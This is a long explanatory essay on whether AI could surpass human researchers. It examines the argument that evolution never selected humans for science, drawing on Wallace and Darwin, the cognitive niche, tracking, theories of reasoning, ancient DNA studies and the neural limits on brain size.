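# Human limits in scientific reasoning and whether AI could surpass human researchers

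## The argument that evolution left room above human researchers

According to the argument from selection, AI could exceed human researchers because evolution never selected humans for research, while developers can train AI for it. On this view, the human brain evolved for staying alive and raising children, and people have only recently used it for physics and chemistry. It would be a coincidence if it were also about as good at these subjects as anything could be.

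The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make this argument briefly in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a long paper on what would follow if AI sped up research. They argue that humans manage science only by repurposing a general reasoning ability that kept their ancestors alive, whereas AI systems "could be intensely optimised for producing research contributions". A system might spend the equivalent of a million years learning a branch of mathematics that is five years old, or work on one problem for thousands of human lifetimes. They see no reason in principle why the advantage should apply to drudgery but not to the kind of insight people associate with Einstein.

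The passage is brief because it is only one part of a reply to readers who expect slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment to hold AI back. MacAskill and Moorhouse list advantages that might make up for these constraints, beginning with the point about evolution, but they do not argue for it step by step. Explaining the steps requires some background on how natural selection works and how developers train an AI model.

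### Selection and training

Organisms differ from one another, and their offspring inherit many of the differences. Inherited traits that lead to more surviving offspring become more common. Selection pressure is how strongly a trait affects the number of surviving offspring, and so how fast evolution changes that trait.

Small selection pressures compound over generations. Suppose, in the simplest textbook model, that carriers of a gene variant leave 1% more surviving offspring than everyone else. After 1,000 generations (about 25,000 years for humans), the ratio of carriers to non-carriers has grown about 21,000-fold, enough to take the variant from one person in 10,000 to two in three. With an advantage of 0.01%, the ratio grows by only about a tenth over the same period. Natural selection would not act on a talent that made no difference to how many children a person raised, however much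 later generations might value it.

*The Selfish Machine*, a paper on evolution and advanced AI, repeats Richard Dawkins's point that natural selection is the only natural mechanism known to produce complex working organs. But many useful abilities are by-products of traits that evolution selected for, and were not themselves selected for. Reading, for example, relies on eyes and a capacity for language that evolved for other reasons. Writing is about five thousand years old, and most people who have lived since then never learned it.

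An AI model, for its part, is a program containing a very large set of adjustable numbers, or weights, that turn an input into an output. Developers choose a target and a way of scoring how far the output falls short of it. Call the shortfall L. For each weight w, the training program works out how L would change if w moved slightly, and then shifts w a small step in the direction that lowers L:

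w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over an enormous number of examples. A language model is usually trained first to predict the next word of a text, and later rounds of training can reward whole pieces of work, such as a proof that a computer verifies. Natural selection depends on how many descendants an organism leaves, which is affected by everything from immunity to charm. Training can instead reward a single line of reasoning for the one quality the developers want, provided they can measure it.

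### The four premises

The argument from selection then comes to this:

1. Evolution did not select humans for science.
2. An ability that evolution did not select for probably falls short of what is possible.
3. Developers can train AI for research directly, and without the biological constraints on the brain.
4. There is enough room above the best human researchers to matter.

The distinctive part of the argument depends on the historical claim that evolution did little to select for research ability. That claim would be false if, for hundreds of thousands of years, people who were better at forming and testing guesses about prey, weather and one another raised more children. Research ability would then be like eyesight, which selection improved over a long period, and we couldn't infer that humans fall short from a lack of selection. AI might still surpass human researchers, just as a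 motorcycle outruns a cheetah despite the cheetah's long selection for speed. But the case for AI would then have to rest on engineering rather than human origins.

An ability's evolutionary history alone doesn't show how good it is, so the argument needs the step from "not selected for" to "falls short". That step is only probable, because by-products can be excellent. The US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate artillery tables, but its first big job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. It could do both because its designers had built a general machine. If human reasoning is general in a similar way, its origins in survival may not limit it much.

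The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both gave reasons to think that evolution left room above human researchers. Moravec thought abstract reasoning was a recent trick that humans have barely mastered. Bostrom argued from timing. In a 2014 passage that MacAskill and Moorhouse quote, he called humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", a niche they filled because they got there first. His argument has some force because culture changes much faster than genes do. A lineage that is slowly growing cleverer will therefore start building a civilisation almost as soon as it can, before it has time to evolve to be better suited to the work. That would put humans near the bottom of the range of minds that can do science, but it doesn't show how far up the range extends.

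Greater intelligence also has biological drawbacks. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that it often requires more energy and slower maturation, and that its benefits are less likely to outweigh these drawbacks in animals that die young. Selection therefore tends to stop favoring greater intelligence once it no longer leads to more offspring. There is no reason to expect that point to produce the best possible researcher, or even the best researcher whose brain could fit in a human-sized skull.

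A gap between human ability and what is possible matters in practice only if someone can build a system to fill it. The premise about training is that someone can, and it combines a claim about targets with a claim about hardware. The case for the hardware claim is fairly concrete. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, lists the ways in which digital systems differ from brains. Digital systems can take in several books in seconds and hold far more in working memory. Operators can copy them along with everything they have learned, and the copies can pool their experience. All of these advantages grow with more computing power.

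The same report includes an opposing concern from the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence. People take in and give out information very slowly compared with how much they process internally, and Lawrence argues that this bottleneck forces them to form deep models and compact abstractions. A machine without the bottleneck may never need to do so. If he is right, this constraint is part of what makes humans good at theory, and removing it would have drawbacks as well as benefits.

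*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes an optimistic case that science is abstract in the way chess and Go are, that its problems are restricted in scope, and that nature does not try to deceive the experimenter. The comparison with chess seems weaker than it first appears, because a training program needs something to score. Chess has a rule that decides who won, but much research has no such rule, or has one that takes decades to apply.

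The remaining premise is that there is room to do science much better than human researchers do. Some tasks have no such room. Nobody, however intelligent, can beat a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses, because perfect play always draws and a ten-year-old can learn it. Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* gives the everyday example of choosing where to get lunch, where it may be mathematically impossible to do much better than thoughtful people already do. If science were like that, the other premises could all be true and the conclusion would still be trivial.

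MacAskill and Moorhouse give one reason to think that evolution left room above human researchers. Human researchers differ only modestly in brain size and years of education, yet in some fields the exceptional ones are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. That figure is based mainly on citations, which reflect fame as well as merit, so it probably overstates the spread in ability. Even a much smaller spread would suggest that, within the human range, small differences between minds can make large differences to output. Forethought's research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) offers separate support. It places the physical limit of training efficiency (how little computation a system needs to learn a given level of skill) well beyond the human brain, noting that people spend only a small part of their lives in focused study and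 that evolution is a blind search. This concerns how efficiently a mind could learn, and leaves open how good a researcher it could become.

### The parts of research ability

Research ability is how much good science a researcher produces from given time, data and equipment. Speed counts under this definition, so a copy of an ordinary chemist that thought ten times faster would have more research ability than the original. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) does not treat extra speed as extra intelligence, so a machine could become a better researcher without becoming "smarter" in his sense.

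The ability has parts, and the argument from selection does not bear equally on all of them.

Knowledge is the clearest case. AI's advantage in storing facts hardly needs an evolutionary explanation. But knowledge also includes knowing which facts matter. The education paper *Development and Implementation of an AI Tutor To Scaffold Problem-Solving* divides expert problem solving into planning, execution and reflection, and planning includes working out which knowledge of the field is relevant.

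Researchers reason from what is known to what might be true. In *Scientific Impact and Its Role in Scientific Reasoning*, psychologists describe this reasoning as largely inductive, with no guaranteed answers, and break it into processes such as recognising that a problem exists, defining it and representing it. They give the example of a run of patients with coughs and fevers whose other symptoms fit no known illness. Someone has to notice that this is odd before anyone can ask whether a new virus is the cause.

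Research taste is skill at choosing which questions, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Experimental skill is getting the chosen experiment to work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of AI systems on machine-learning research, separates the two. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI model, the same one in every run, writes and runs all the code. Differences in the final score therefore come mainly from how well the tested model chooses and interprets experiments. But the test fixes the research problem in advance, and choosing the problem is a large part of taste. *IdeaTaste* (2026) included the choice of problem, along with what to read and which methods to try, and found that AI agents fell well short of human research communities.

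Discussions of intelligence tend to leave out persistence. Geoffrey Hinton worked on neural networks for years before most of his field took them seriously. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) used his example in written instructions that told AI agents to adopt a distinct research taste and keep it after the next failed experiment. A machine does not get bored or need tenure, but it is less clear whether it will stick with the right unpopular idea, because that takes judgement as well as stamina.

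### Four conclusions and three yardsticks

People who accept the premises often conflate conclusions of very different strength: that AI *can* exceed human researchers, that it *will*, that it will do so *soon*, and that it will do so *by a wide margin*.

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He gives each level its own premise, allowing centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each of the next two steps. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. This condition separates the claim that such a machine can be built from the claim that it will be, because governments or companies could decide not to build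 a machine that the laws of nature allow.

The argument from human evolution can't tell us when AI might surpass human researchers, so the claim that it will happen soon needs different evidence. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it "fairly likely" that AI will match the best human performance at research within the coming years. They base this forecast on growth in computing power, better algorithms and rising test scores, not on what brains evolved for.

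One way to measure the margin above human researchers is in units of the gap between a median expert and a top expert. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, forecasters describe a scenario in which AI researchers end up about three times that gap above the top human expert. They put little faith in the specific figures, but the unit is useful because it expresses a "wide" margin in terms of a difference people can observe.

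Whether AI could surpass human researchers also depends on whether the comparison is with the median researcher, the best individual, or a whole field. Genewein and colleagues use the highest of these standards for superintelligence, requiring a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. Jaffe and Sherburn chose a lower standard. They recruited 24 experts for eight tasks and used the best attempt on each as their baseline. A model that beats this baseline has outperformed the best of a handful of able people, each limited to a fixed amount of computing time, which is a real achievement but far short of beating the best person in the field.

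The argument from selection is mostly about individual brains, which limits what it can show about the best human research. A field has instruments, journals and rivals who look for mistakes, and its members' different tastes lead them to explore many directions at once. Every researcher might have serious weaknesses because evolution did not select for scientific ability, yet the field as a whole could largely compensate for them. AI systems can also form groups, and Genewein and colleagues have collectives particularly in mind when they call it unlikely that AI would level off near human intelligence.

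### The older argument from evolution

This argument is easy to confuse with an earlier one, the argument that human-level AI must be feasible because evolution, a blind process, has already produced human-level intelligence. Moravec compared this to flight, which birds and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it.

Shulman and Bostrom set out the argument in steps: evolution produced human intelligence, so producing it is not especially hard for an evolutionary process, so it is not extremely difficult for engineers, who will therefore probably manage it before long. The first inference is open to an objection. Even if intelligent life arose on only one in 10^1000 of the planets that have life, the inhabitants of that planet would find that evolution had produced them. Anyone able to ask the question will see a success, so the success alone cannot show how likely it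 was. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that other evidence, such as the timing of evolutionary steps, could wholly or partly defuse the objection, depending on unsettled questions about how to reason from one's own existence.

They also considered a more literal version, in which engineers rerun evolution on computers. By their estimate, simulating a billion years of nervous systems within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10^16. They thought clever shortcuts might reduce the requirement by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but had no good way to tell which.

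Both versions support only the claim that AI could reach the human level. They rely on what evolution achieved, whereas the argument from selection starts with existing human researchers and relies on what evolution did not select for. Luck in the evolution of human intelligence therefore affects the arguments differently. However improbable that intelligence was, humans exist, and we can still ask how their science compares with the best possible. But luck would weaken the premise about training, since engineers might struggle to improve on a design that evolution reached only by a fluke.

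The two arguments share one observation. Shulman and Bostrom note that much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune defenses against constantly evolving parasites. They use this to suggest that engineers could reach human-level intelligence with far less computation than evolution needed. The argument from selection requires the more specific claim that even the selection pressure on human intelligence favored something other than science.

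## Whether humans were selected for scientific reasoning

The claim that evolution did not select humans for science is much older than the debate about AI. In the 1860s Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, decided that their theory could not explain the human mind, and mathematics was one of his main examples. He proposed that a higher intelligence had guided human evolution, which few biologists accept. But the problem he raised is close to the first premise of the argument from selection, and several answers to it count against that premise.

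### Wallace and Darwin

In *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870), Wallace began from a principle he shared with Darwin, that selection improves an animal only as far as it needs to beat its rivals and cannot prepare an organ for future use. Comparing skulls, he put the average brain sizes of apes, of the foraging peoples he called savages, and of Europeans in the ratio 10 to 26 to 32. He thought a forager's life demanded little more thought than a wolf's, so a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's should have been enough, but the forager's actual brain was "beyond the needs of its possessor". He also thought early humans had no use for the abstract ideas of number and form that make arithmetic and geometry possible. He concluded that selection could not have produced these ideas, and inferred that some intelligence had bred humans for a purpose, as people breed dray-horses.

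Wallace returned to the problem in *Darwinism Applied to Man* (1889) with a dilemma. Either prehistoric people lacked mathematical ability, and it had grown to the level of Newton and Gauss in a very short time, or they had it and neither they nor their ancestors had ever used it. Wallace found the second option even harder to believe, but most modern explanations are versions of it, in which mathematics is a by-product of abilities that people use every day.

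He also argued that because selection acts by life and death, it should bring everyone to about the same standard in whatever matters for survival. If the average is 100, most individuals should fall between 80 and 120, and he believed that running speed, eyesight and skill at following a trail varied about that much. But he guessed that fewer than one person in a hundred had real mathematical ability, and that a first-class mathematician was a hundred or even a thousand times better at mathematics than an ordinary person.

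But he measured the two kinds of trait differently. A sprinter who is 5% faster than the rest of the field may win every race, and someone who counted victories instead of seconds would conclude that sprinting ability varies enormously. Mathematical achievement is more like a count of victories, and it also reflects years of training, so its huge spread doesn't show that the underlying ability escaped selection.

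Before reading Wallace's article, Darwin wrote to him in March 1869 that he hoped Wallace had not "murdered too completely your own and my child", meaning natural selection. After reading it, he replied on 14 April that "I differ grievously from you" and that he saw no need for an additional cause. In *The Descent of Man*, he publicly disputed Wallace's picture of how foragers live. He pointed out that foragers had spread across the world with weapons, traps and rafts, and with fire, which made hard roots digestible and poisonous ones safe. Darwin credited these inventions to observation, memory, curiosity, imagination and reason, all of which selection would have favored. He wrote only that higher powers such as abstraction probably followed from the improvement and exercise of the other faculties.

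Darwin was right about foraging, and Wallace's low opinion of foragers now looks wrong. Darwin's answer on mathematics is weaker. A better trap brings in more food, but he didn't explain how a mind that evolved to make traps could also do something as different as proving theorems.

### The cognitive niche

In *The Cognitive Niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) tried to supply the missing explanation with two hypotheses. The first is that humans evolved to rely on knowledge to survive. Plants and animals defend themselves with poisons, shells, speed and stealth. These defenses change only at the pace of evolution, but people who can work out causes and effects can find ways around them within a lifetime. The examples in the paper's abstract include traps, coordinated game drives and the removal of toxins from plants. Know-how is also good to trade because a person who teaches it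 still has it. People who lived by knowledge would therefore have benefited from cooperating. In *Language as an Adaptation to the Cognitive Niche*, Pinker (2013) argued that language is part of the same way of life because it lets people pass such knowledge on.

The second hypothesis, in Pinker's account, is that humans can take mental abilities that evolved for handling objects and dealing with other people, apply them by metaphor to abstract subjects, and combine them. Pupils learn to think of numbers as places along a line, and physicists describe heat as something that flows. Someone who can think about places and flows, and combine ideas according to rules, may be able to reach calculus without any faculty that evolved for it. *Did humans evolve to fill a "cognitive niche"?* (2010), on the biology site Why Evolution Is True, says this answer to Wallace "may well be right".

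The first hypothesis has better support than the second. Foragers do all the things on Pinker's list and depend on them to survive. Metaphors are easy to find in scientific language, but they show how scientists talk. It is hard to test whether the metaphors also made scientific thinking possible.

The archaeological record is also hard to reconcile with the first hypothesis. The handbook chapter *The Evolution of Intelligence* (2013) describes more than a million years in which the handaxe was almost the only tool in that record and its design barely changed. *Homo erectus*, one of its makers, had a brain about three-quarters the size of a modern one. If working out causes gave such a large advantage, one would expect more inventions. Wooden traps and knotted cords rot, so some inventions may be missing from the record, but decay seems unlikely to explain so few over such a long period.

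Other researchers agree that selection favored thinking but disagree about the kind. *The origins of human cumulative culture* suggests that foraging made people depend on one another, which strengthened selection for passing on culture efficiently and solving problems together. *The evolution of language by sexual selection* restates Wallace's puzzle, that human intelligence goes well beyond what life on the savannah required, and proposes mate choice as the explanation. A mind that evolved to copy good ideas or impress a mate with clever talk might be worse at finding things out than one that evolved to outwit prey.

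### Tracking and arguing

The best argument that humans evolved to do something like science comes from hunting. Louis Liebenberg, who studied tracking with hunters in the Kalahari, argued in *The Art of Tracking* (1990) that tracking may be the oldest form of science. On soft sand a hunter can follow one print to the next, but on stony ground there may be only an occasional scuffed pebble or bent stalk, and searching for every sign takes too long. The tracker has to guess what the animal was doing, for example that a tired kudu was making for the shade by the riverbed. If the guess is right, there should be signs at certain places along the way, so the tracker goes to look. If they are missing, the tracker drops the guess and makes another. Liebenberg calls this speculative tracking.

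The philosopher Peter Carruthers built on this work in *The Roots of Scientific Reasoning* (2002). He argued that trackers infer the best explanation of scattered evidence about events nobody saw, and that they choose between rival explanations much as scientists do. In his view, people had the mental abilities needed for science long before anyone did science, and the scientific revolution depended more on new circumstances than on a new kind of mind. This is a particular problem for Wallace's position, because he had counted following a trail among the abilities that selection clearly shaped.

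If tracking is to refute the premise that humans were not selected for scientific reasoning, better trackers must also have raised more children. In *Why Do Good Hunters Have Higher Reproductive Success?* (2004), Eric Alden Smith reviewed data from five societies and found that good hunters had more children than other men their age. But hunting also takes stamina, eyesight and nerve, and Smith's comparison doesn't separate these from reasoning.

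Tracking also differs from research in that a tracker's hypothesis is about one animal on one day, while a scientist often wants a law that holds everywhere. The tracker learns within hours whether the guess was right. Trackers have also known antelopes since childhood, whereas research often concerns things far outside everyday experience, where intuitive theories can mislead. The tracking hypothesis is therefore a good argument that selection favored guessing at hidden causes and checking the guesses, but it gives much less reason to think selection favored measurement, long calculations or theories of things nobody can see.

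Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) that reasoning evolved for arguing, that is, for finding reasons that persuade other people and judging the reasons they give. This theory would explain why people tend to look for evidence that supports their own side, since such evidence helps them persuade others.

The theories differ most about how well a person reasons alone. If tracking shaped human reasoning, individuals should be fairly good at testing their own ideas, at least on questions that get a quick answer, because a hunter who clung to a bad guess would lose the animal. If arguing shaped it, people on their own should mostly collect reasons for what they already believe, but should be quick to spot a weak argument from someone else. Groups whose members disagree but all want the right answer should then do far better than the same people working separately.

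Results on the Wason selection task, a well-known puzzle, support this. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Most choose the vowel and the even number, although only the vowel and the odd number can reveal a violation. In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), David Moshman and Molly Geil found that 9% of students solved the puzzle alone, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. Only about 40% of such groups would include a solver by chance, so some groups must have reached through discussion an answer that none of their members would have found alone.

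For abstract problems, this is good evidence for Mercier and Sperber's theory. It is weaker evidence against the tracking hypothesis, because people do much better on the same puzzle when it concerns something familiar, such as checking who in a bar is old enough to drink. Both theories could be partly right, since trackers also argue with one another about what the signs mean.

Both theories count against a strong version of the premise that humans were not selected for scientific reasoning. According to one, selection favored people who test guesses, and according to the other, it favored people who criticise them. Science depends on both. The theories differ on where the ability lies. If Mercier and Sperber are right, lone researchers are poor critics of their own work because human reasoning did not evolve for self-criticism, and much of what makes humans good at science is found only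 in groups.

### Older circuits in the mathematical brain

If mathematics is a by-product, it should depend on parts of the brain that evolved for something else. Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen made this prediction precise in *Cultural Recycling of Cortical Maps* (2007). Reading and arithmetic are too recent for brain regions to have evolved for them, so Dehaene and Cohen argued that each must take over circuits that already did a similar job, and is limited by what those circuits can do. Reading fits the idea well, since people who read very different scripts use nearly the same small area on the underside of the left half of the brain, within the system that recognises objects. For arithmetic, the main candidate is the intraparietal sulcus, a fold towards the top and back of the brain. Monkeys also have neurons there that respond to the number of objects they see.

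Marie Amalric and Dehaene tested whether this extends to higher mathematics in *Origins of the Brain Networks for Advanced Mathematics in Expert Mathematicians* (2016). They scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 equally qualified academics from other fields. The subjects heard statements from algebra, analysis, topology and geometry, along with non-mathematical statements, and judged whether each was true, false or meaningless. In the mathematicians only, statements from all four branches activated the same set of regions on both sides of the brain, including the intraparietal sulcus. Those regions were largely outside the language areas and overlapped with the regions that respond to simple numbers and formulas in non-mathematicians.

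The result fits a by-product account, and it counts against the idea that advanced mathematics is mainly an extension of language. It doesn't settle where the ability came from. Each point in a brain scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so two tasks can activate the same spot through different cells. Everyone in the study had also learned arithmetic at school, and schooling may have tied numbers and higher mathematics together. A scan also can't show what a circuit evolved to do, though the similar neurons in monkeys suggest that this one is old.

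### How much selection can do

People have done science in the modern sense for only about 400 years. Could selection have made them better at it in that time? Geneticists estimate such changes with the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

R is the response, the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. S, the selection differential, is the average of the parents, weighted by how many children each has, minus the average of the whole population. The heritability h² is the share of the variation between people that comes from genetic differences that parents reliably pass on. If tall people have more children but height depends entirely on diet, h² is zero and the next generation is no taller.

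As a hypothetical example, suppose scientific ability has a heritability of 0.5 and its selection differential has been 0.02 standard deviations in every generation since Galileo. Average ability would then rise by 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 standard deviations per generation. Over 16 generations of 25 years each, the gain would be 0.16 standard deviations, or between two and three IQ points. Even this small gain assumes that people with scientific talent kept having more children than everyone else.

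Selection had much longer to act in prehistory. Even with a selection differential a hundred times smaller, the same equation gives a change of a full standard deviation over 10,000 generations, or 250,000 years. The equation is not reliable over such a long period, since heritability changes and selection can reverse. But it shows why the argument has to be about foragers, because any effect selection had on scientific ability came almost entirely before science existed.

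It could also have done so without anyone doing anything like science. When the same genes affect two traits, selection on one changes the other, an effect that geneticists call a correlated response. Darwin knew the general fact as the "principle of correlation", and warned readers not to forget it when judging which features selection had produced. If everyday reasoning is trait x and scientific reasoning is trait y, and both are measured in standard deviations, the correlated response per generation is

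CR = r · hₓ · hᵧ · Sₓ

Here hₓ and hᵧ are the square roots of the two heritabilities, and r is the genetic correlation, which is 1 if the same genetic differences raise both traits in proportion and 0 if their genetic influences are unrelated. We can reuse the invented figures, with both heritabilities at 0.5 and selection of 0.02 acting only on everyday reasoning. If the genetic correlation is 0.8, scientific reasoning rises by 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.008 standard deviations per generation, four-fifths as fast as everyday reasoning.

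A lot therefore depends on r, which was probably well above zero, although nobody can measure it in people who died 100,000 years ago. People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others, partly for genetic reasons. Some evolutionary psychologists have held that the mind consists of hundreds or thousands of separate modules, each evolved to solve one problem of forager life. If so, r could have been low, and good hunters might have passed on very little that was useful for physics. But *The Evolution of Intelligence* reports that neuroscience has not found nearly that many modules. However high r was, the correlated response would have ended once selection stopped improving everyday reasoning.

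### What ancient DNA adds

In *The cognitive niche*, Pinker wrote that his hypotheses were testable in principle because selection leaves statistical traces in the genome. The largest search for such traces so far is *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026), from David Reich's group at Harvard. The group analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. For each genetic variant, they estimated how common it should have been in a person's population, given how closely that person was related to everyone else in the sample. They then tested whether knowing when the person lived improved the estimate. If a variant kept becoming more common across times and places by more than migration could explain, selection was the likely cause.

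Thousands of genetic variants each affect test results very slightly, so the team also used polygenic scores. To calculate these, geneticists find which variants are associated with higher test results in people alive today. They then add up a person's variants, giving more weight to those with stronger associations. The average polygenic score for intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations over ten thousand years, with a margin of error of 0.12, mostly before about 2,000 years ago.

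Selection probably caused the trend. A related score, for years of schooling, also rose when the team recalculated it with associations from East Asian populations. This rules out the most obvious error, a false trend caused by ancient migrations within Europe. Associations measured within families also supported a rise, though less firmly. It is harder to determine what selection was acting on.

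The score for household income rose even more than the one for intelligence tests, by 1.12 standard deviations. Stone Age farmers had no salaries, so selection must have favored some other effect of those variants, and the same may be true of the variants in the intelligence score. Akbari and colleagues acknowledge this. They found that the variants overlap heavily with ones that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection could have acted on metabolism. Splitting the schooling score into a cognitive and a non-cognitive part didn't show whether selection favored cognition, because both parts rose and the difference between them was not significant. The score for brain volume showed no trend.

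The change of 0.74 standard deviations is also a change in the score, not in intelligence. If the score explained a tenth of the variation in test results (another invented figure), a rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score would predict a rise of only about 0.23 standard deviations in the results. Even this prediction relies on associations found in industrial societies with schools, and the same variants may have had other effects in people who lived without writing.

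The study is weak evidence that ancient West Eurasians became better at reasoning, and it provides very little evidence about science. It covers one region and roughly the last ten thousand years, but people everywhere can learn mathematics, which suggests that the basic capacity is much older. The timing does fit one part of the argument from selection, because the rise had largely stopped long before modern science began. In Iceland, selection has pushed the schooling score down over the past century.

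### What selection did and did not favor

The first premise can mean that evolution did not select humans for science itself, or that it did not select them for any of the abilities science uses. The narrower claim, about science itself, is almost certainly true. About 16 generations have passed since Galileo, only a tiny fraction of people in each did research, and there is no sign that they left more descendants because of it.

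The broad claim that selection favored none of the abilities behind scientific reasoning is almost certainly false. Foragers needed to work out causes, explain things to one another, and judge what others told them. If Liebenberg and Carruthers are right, tracking animals combined several of these skills in something quite close to scientific method. It is unclear which of these abilities selection favored most.

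The argument from selection therefore supports only the narrow claim, and it is stronger for some parts of research than for others. It is weakest for noticing that something is odd, guessing at a hidden cause and finding flaws in a rival's explanation, because these abilities probably helped people to survive. It is stronger for keeping every step of a fifty-page proof in mind or weighing ten thousand measurements against each other, which no forager had to do. Research taste falls in between, because hunters had to choose which trail to follow but learned by nightfall whether they had chosen well, whereas a scientist may wait thirty years to find out.

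## Whether an ability evolution did not select for falls short of what is possible

Natural selection probably did very little to improve people's ability to follow a fifty-page proof. People might still be about as good at it as any mind could be, since by-products of evolution are sometimes excellent. The second premise of the argument from selection is that people are unlikely to be that good. One useful way to test this premise comes from the debate about human enhancement.

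### Three reasons an evolved trait may be improvable

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) ask when a drug or genetic change is likely to improve a healthy human body. For any proposed change, they ask why people haven't already evolved that way if it would be an improvement. They accept three kinds of answer: the trade-offs have changed since our ancestors lived as foragers, evolution selects for something other than what we value, or evolution could not reach the better design.

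Attention is an example of a changed trade-off. Foragers needed to notice movement at the edge of their vision, because it might be a predator, and rarely had reason to concentrate on something abstract for hours. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that people may therefore be too easily distracted for modern work. They make a similar point about numbers, since foraging societies seem to have needed to count only to five or ten.

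Evolution's goals also differ from people's. Greater mathematical ability might have reduced the number of children a forager raised, and might do the same today, but people could still reasonably want it. Bostrom and Sandberg compare someone trying to improve on evolution's work to a mediocre technician who could never design a car but can turn a BMW into a crude rain collector.

Evolution may fail to reach a better design for several reasons. Genes code for proteins that work in water, so no animal could grow silicon chips in its head, however useful they would be. Selection can also get stuck where every small change makes things worse. People might be better off without an appendix, but a smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so selection can't shrink it away gradually. And selection is slow, so a variant with a small advantage may not have had time to spread.

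All three answers apply to research ability, so they can explain why evolution might have left it unimproved, but they don't establish how much improvement is possible. Bostrom and Sandberg also warn that if nobody can explain how a change would have disadvantaged our ancestors, it probably has a hidden drawback. This warning matters less for building a machine than for altering a living brain, but it still has some force. For example, a mind that never wandered might miss the odd result that starts a new field.

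### What held brains back

The human brain is 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, or about 60% in newborns. A baby's head also has to fit through a birth canal that walking upright keeps narrow. Babies could be born with smaller heads and finish growing later, but a longer childhood made our ancestors more likely to die before having children. Reliable food, caesareans and modern medicine have eased all these limits within a few generations, far too quickly for our genes to adapt.

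Other limits come from neurons. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* explains that neurons in larger brains tend to be further apart, so signals take longer to arrive. Signals travel faster along thicker axons, the fibres that carry them, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and speeds up the signal by only about 40%.

Making neurons smaller also makes them more likely to misfire. A neuron fires when tiny protein gates in its membrane open, and heat can open a gate by accident. A thick axon has so many gates that one opening by accident makes no difference, but an axon 150 to 200 nanometres wide has so few that a single gate can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably misfire about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would misfire more than 100 times a second.

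As primate brains evolved to be larger, most of their neurons stayed small, which partly solved the problem of added weight. A rodent brain with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, would weigh 45 kilograms, while a human brain weighs 1.4 kilograms.

These limits arguably support the premise better than anything about prehistoric life does, because they would restrict even an ability that selection strongly favored. Engineers don't have to build with protein gates or limit a machine's power to the energy a forager could get from food. Their materials have limits too, though. In transistors less than about 10 nanometres across, one stray atom can cause unpredictable behavior.

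### Why other primates kept smaller brains

Only one line of primates evolved a brain as large as ours, which is puzzling if larger brains were possible. Carl Shulman offered an explanation in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He described the human brain as essentially a scaled-up primate brain, about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, with a longer childhood to train it. Whether such a brain is worth having depends on how likely the animal is to live long enough to use it. Suppose a small mammal has a 50% chance of dying every three months. If it took 30 months to grow up, only about one in a thousand would survive all ten periods.

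Apes and monkeys face better odds, but a larger brain would benefit them less. Some use sticks to catch termites or rocks to open clams, but they don't actively teach these skills, and groups easily lose them. A young chimpanzee with a better brain would therefore find little more to learn. Human ancestors passed skills on, so each new skill made learning more valuable. Some skills, such as hunting and cooking, also supplied the extra energy a larger brain needs.

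Shulman thinks brain growth stopped because the disadvantages of a larger brain caught up with the benefits. For most of history, disease and hunger killed many people, and energy used by the brain was not available for fighting infection or surviving famine. New harmful mutations also appear in every generation, and selection removes the most damaging ones fastest. If malaria killed more people than slow thinking did, mutations that slightly impaired the brain would have lasted longer than mutations that weakened resistance to malaria.

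Shulman also roughly estimated how much cognitive ability selection left unrealized. Doubling the size of the brain would raise its share of the body's energy from 20% to 40%, and might add two standard deviations of cognitive ability, enough to move an average person into the top 2% or 3%. He extrapolated from a weak correlation between brain size and ability in living people to brains far larger than any that exist in humans, so the figure is only an illustration. But selection could plausibly have stopped while large gains in ability were still possible.

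An animal's chance of surviving childhood shrinks exponentially as childhood gets longer, but AI developers can train a model for twice as long at only about twice the cost.

### The threshold argument

Bostrom (2014) claims in *Science AMA series* that humans are barely intelligent enough to have started a technological civilisation. The claim depends on how slowly brains evolve. If our ancestors' brains tripled in size over three million years, they grew by an average of only about 12% every 300,000 years. So even if humans took 300,000 years to build a civilisation after first becoming able to, they would not have evolved far past the minimum intelligence needed.

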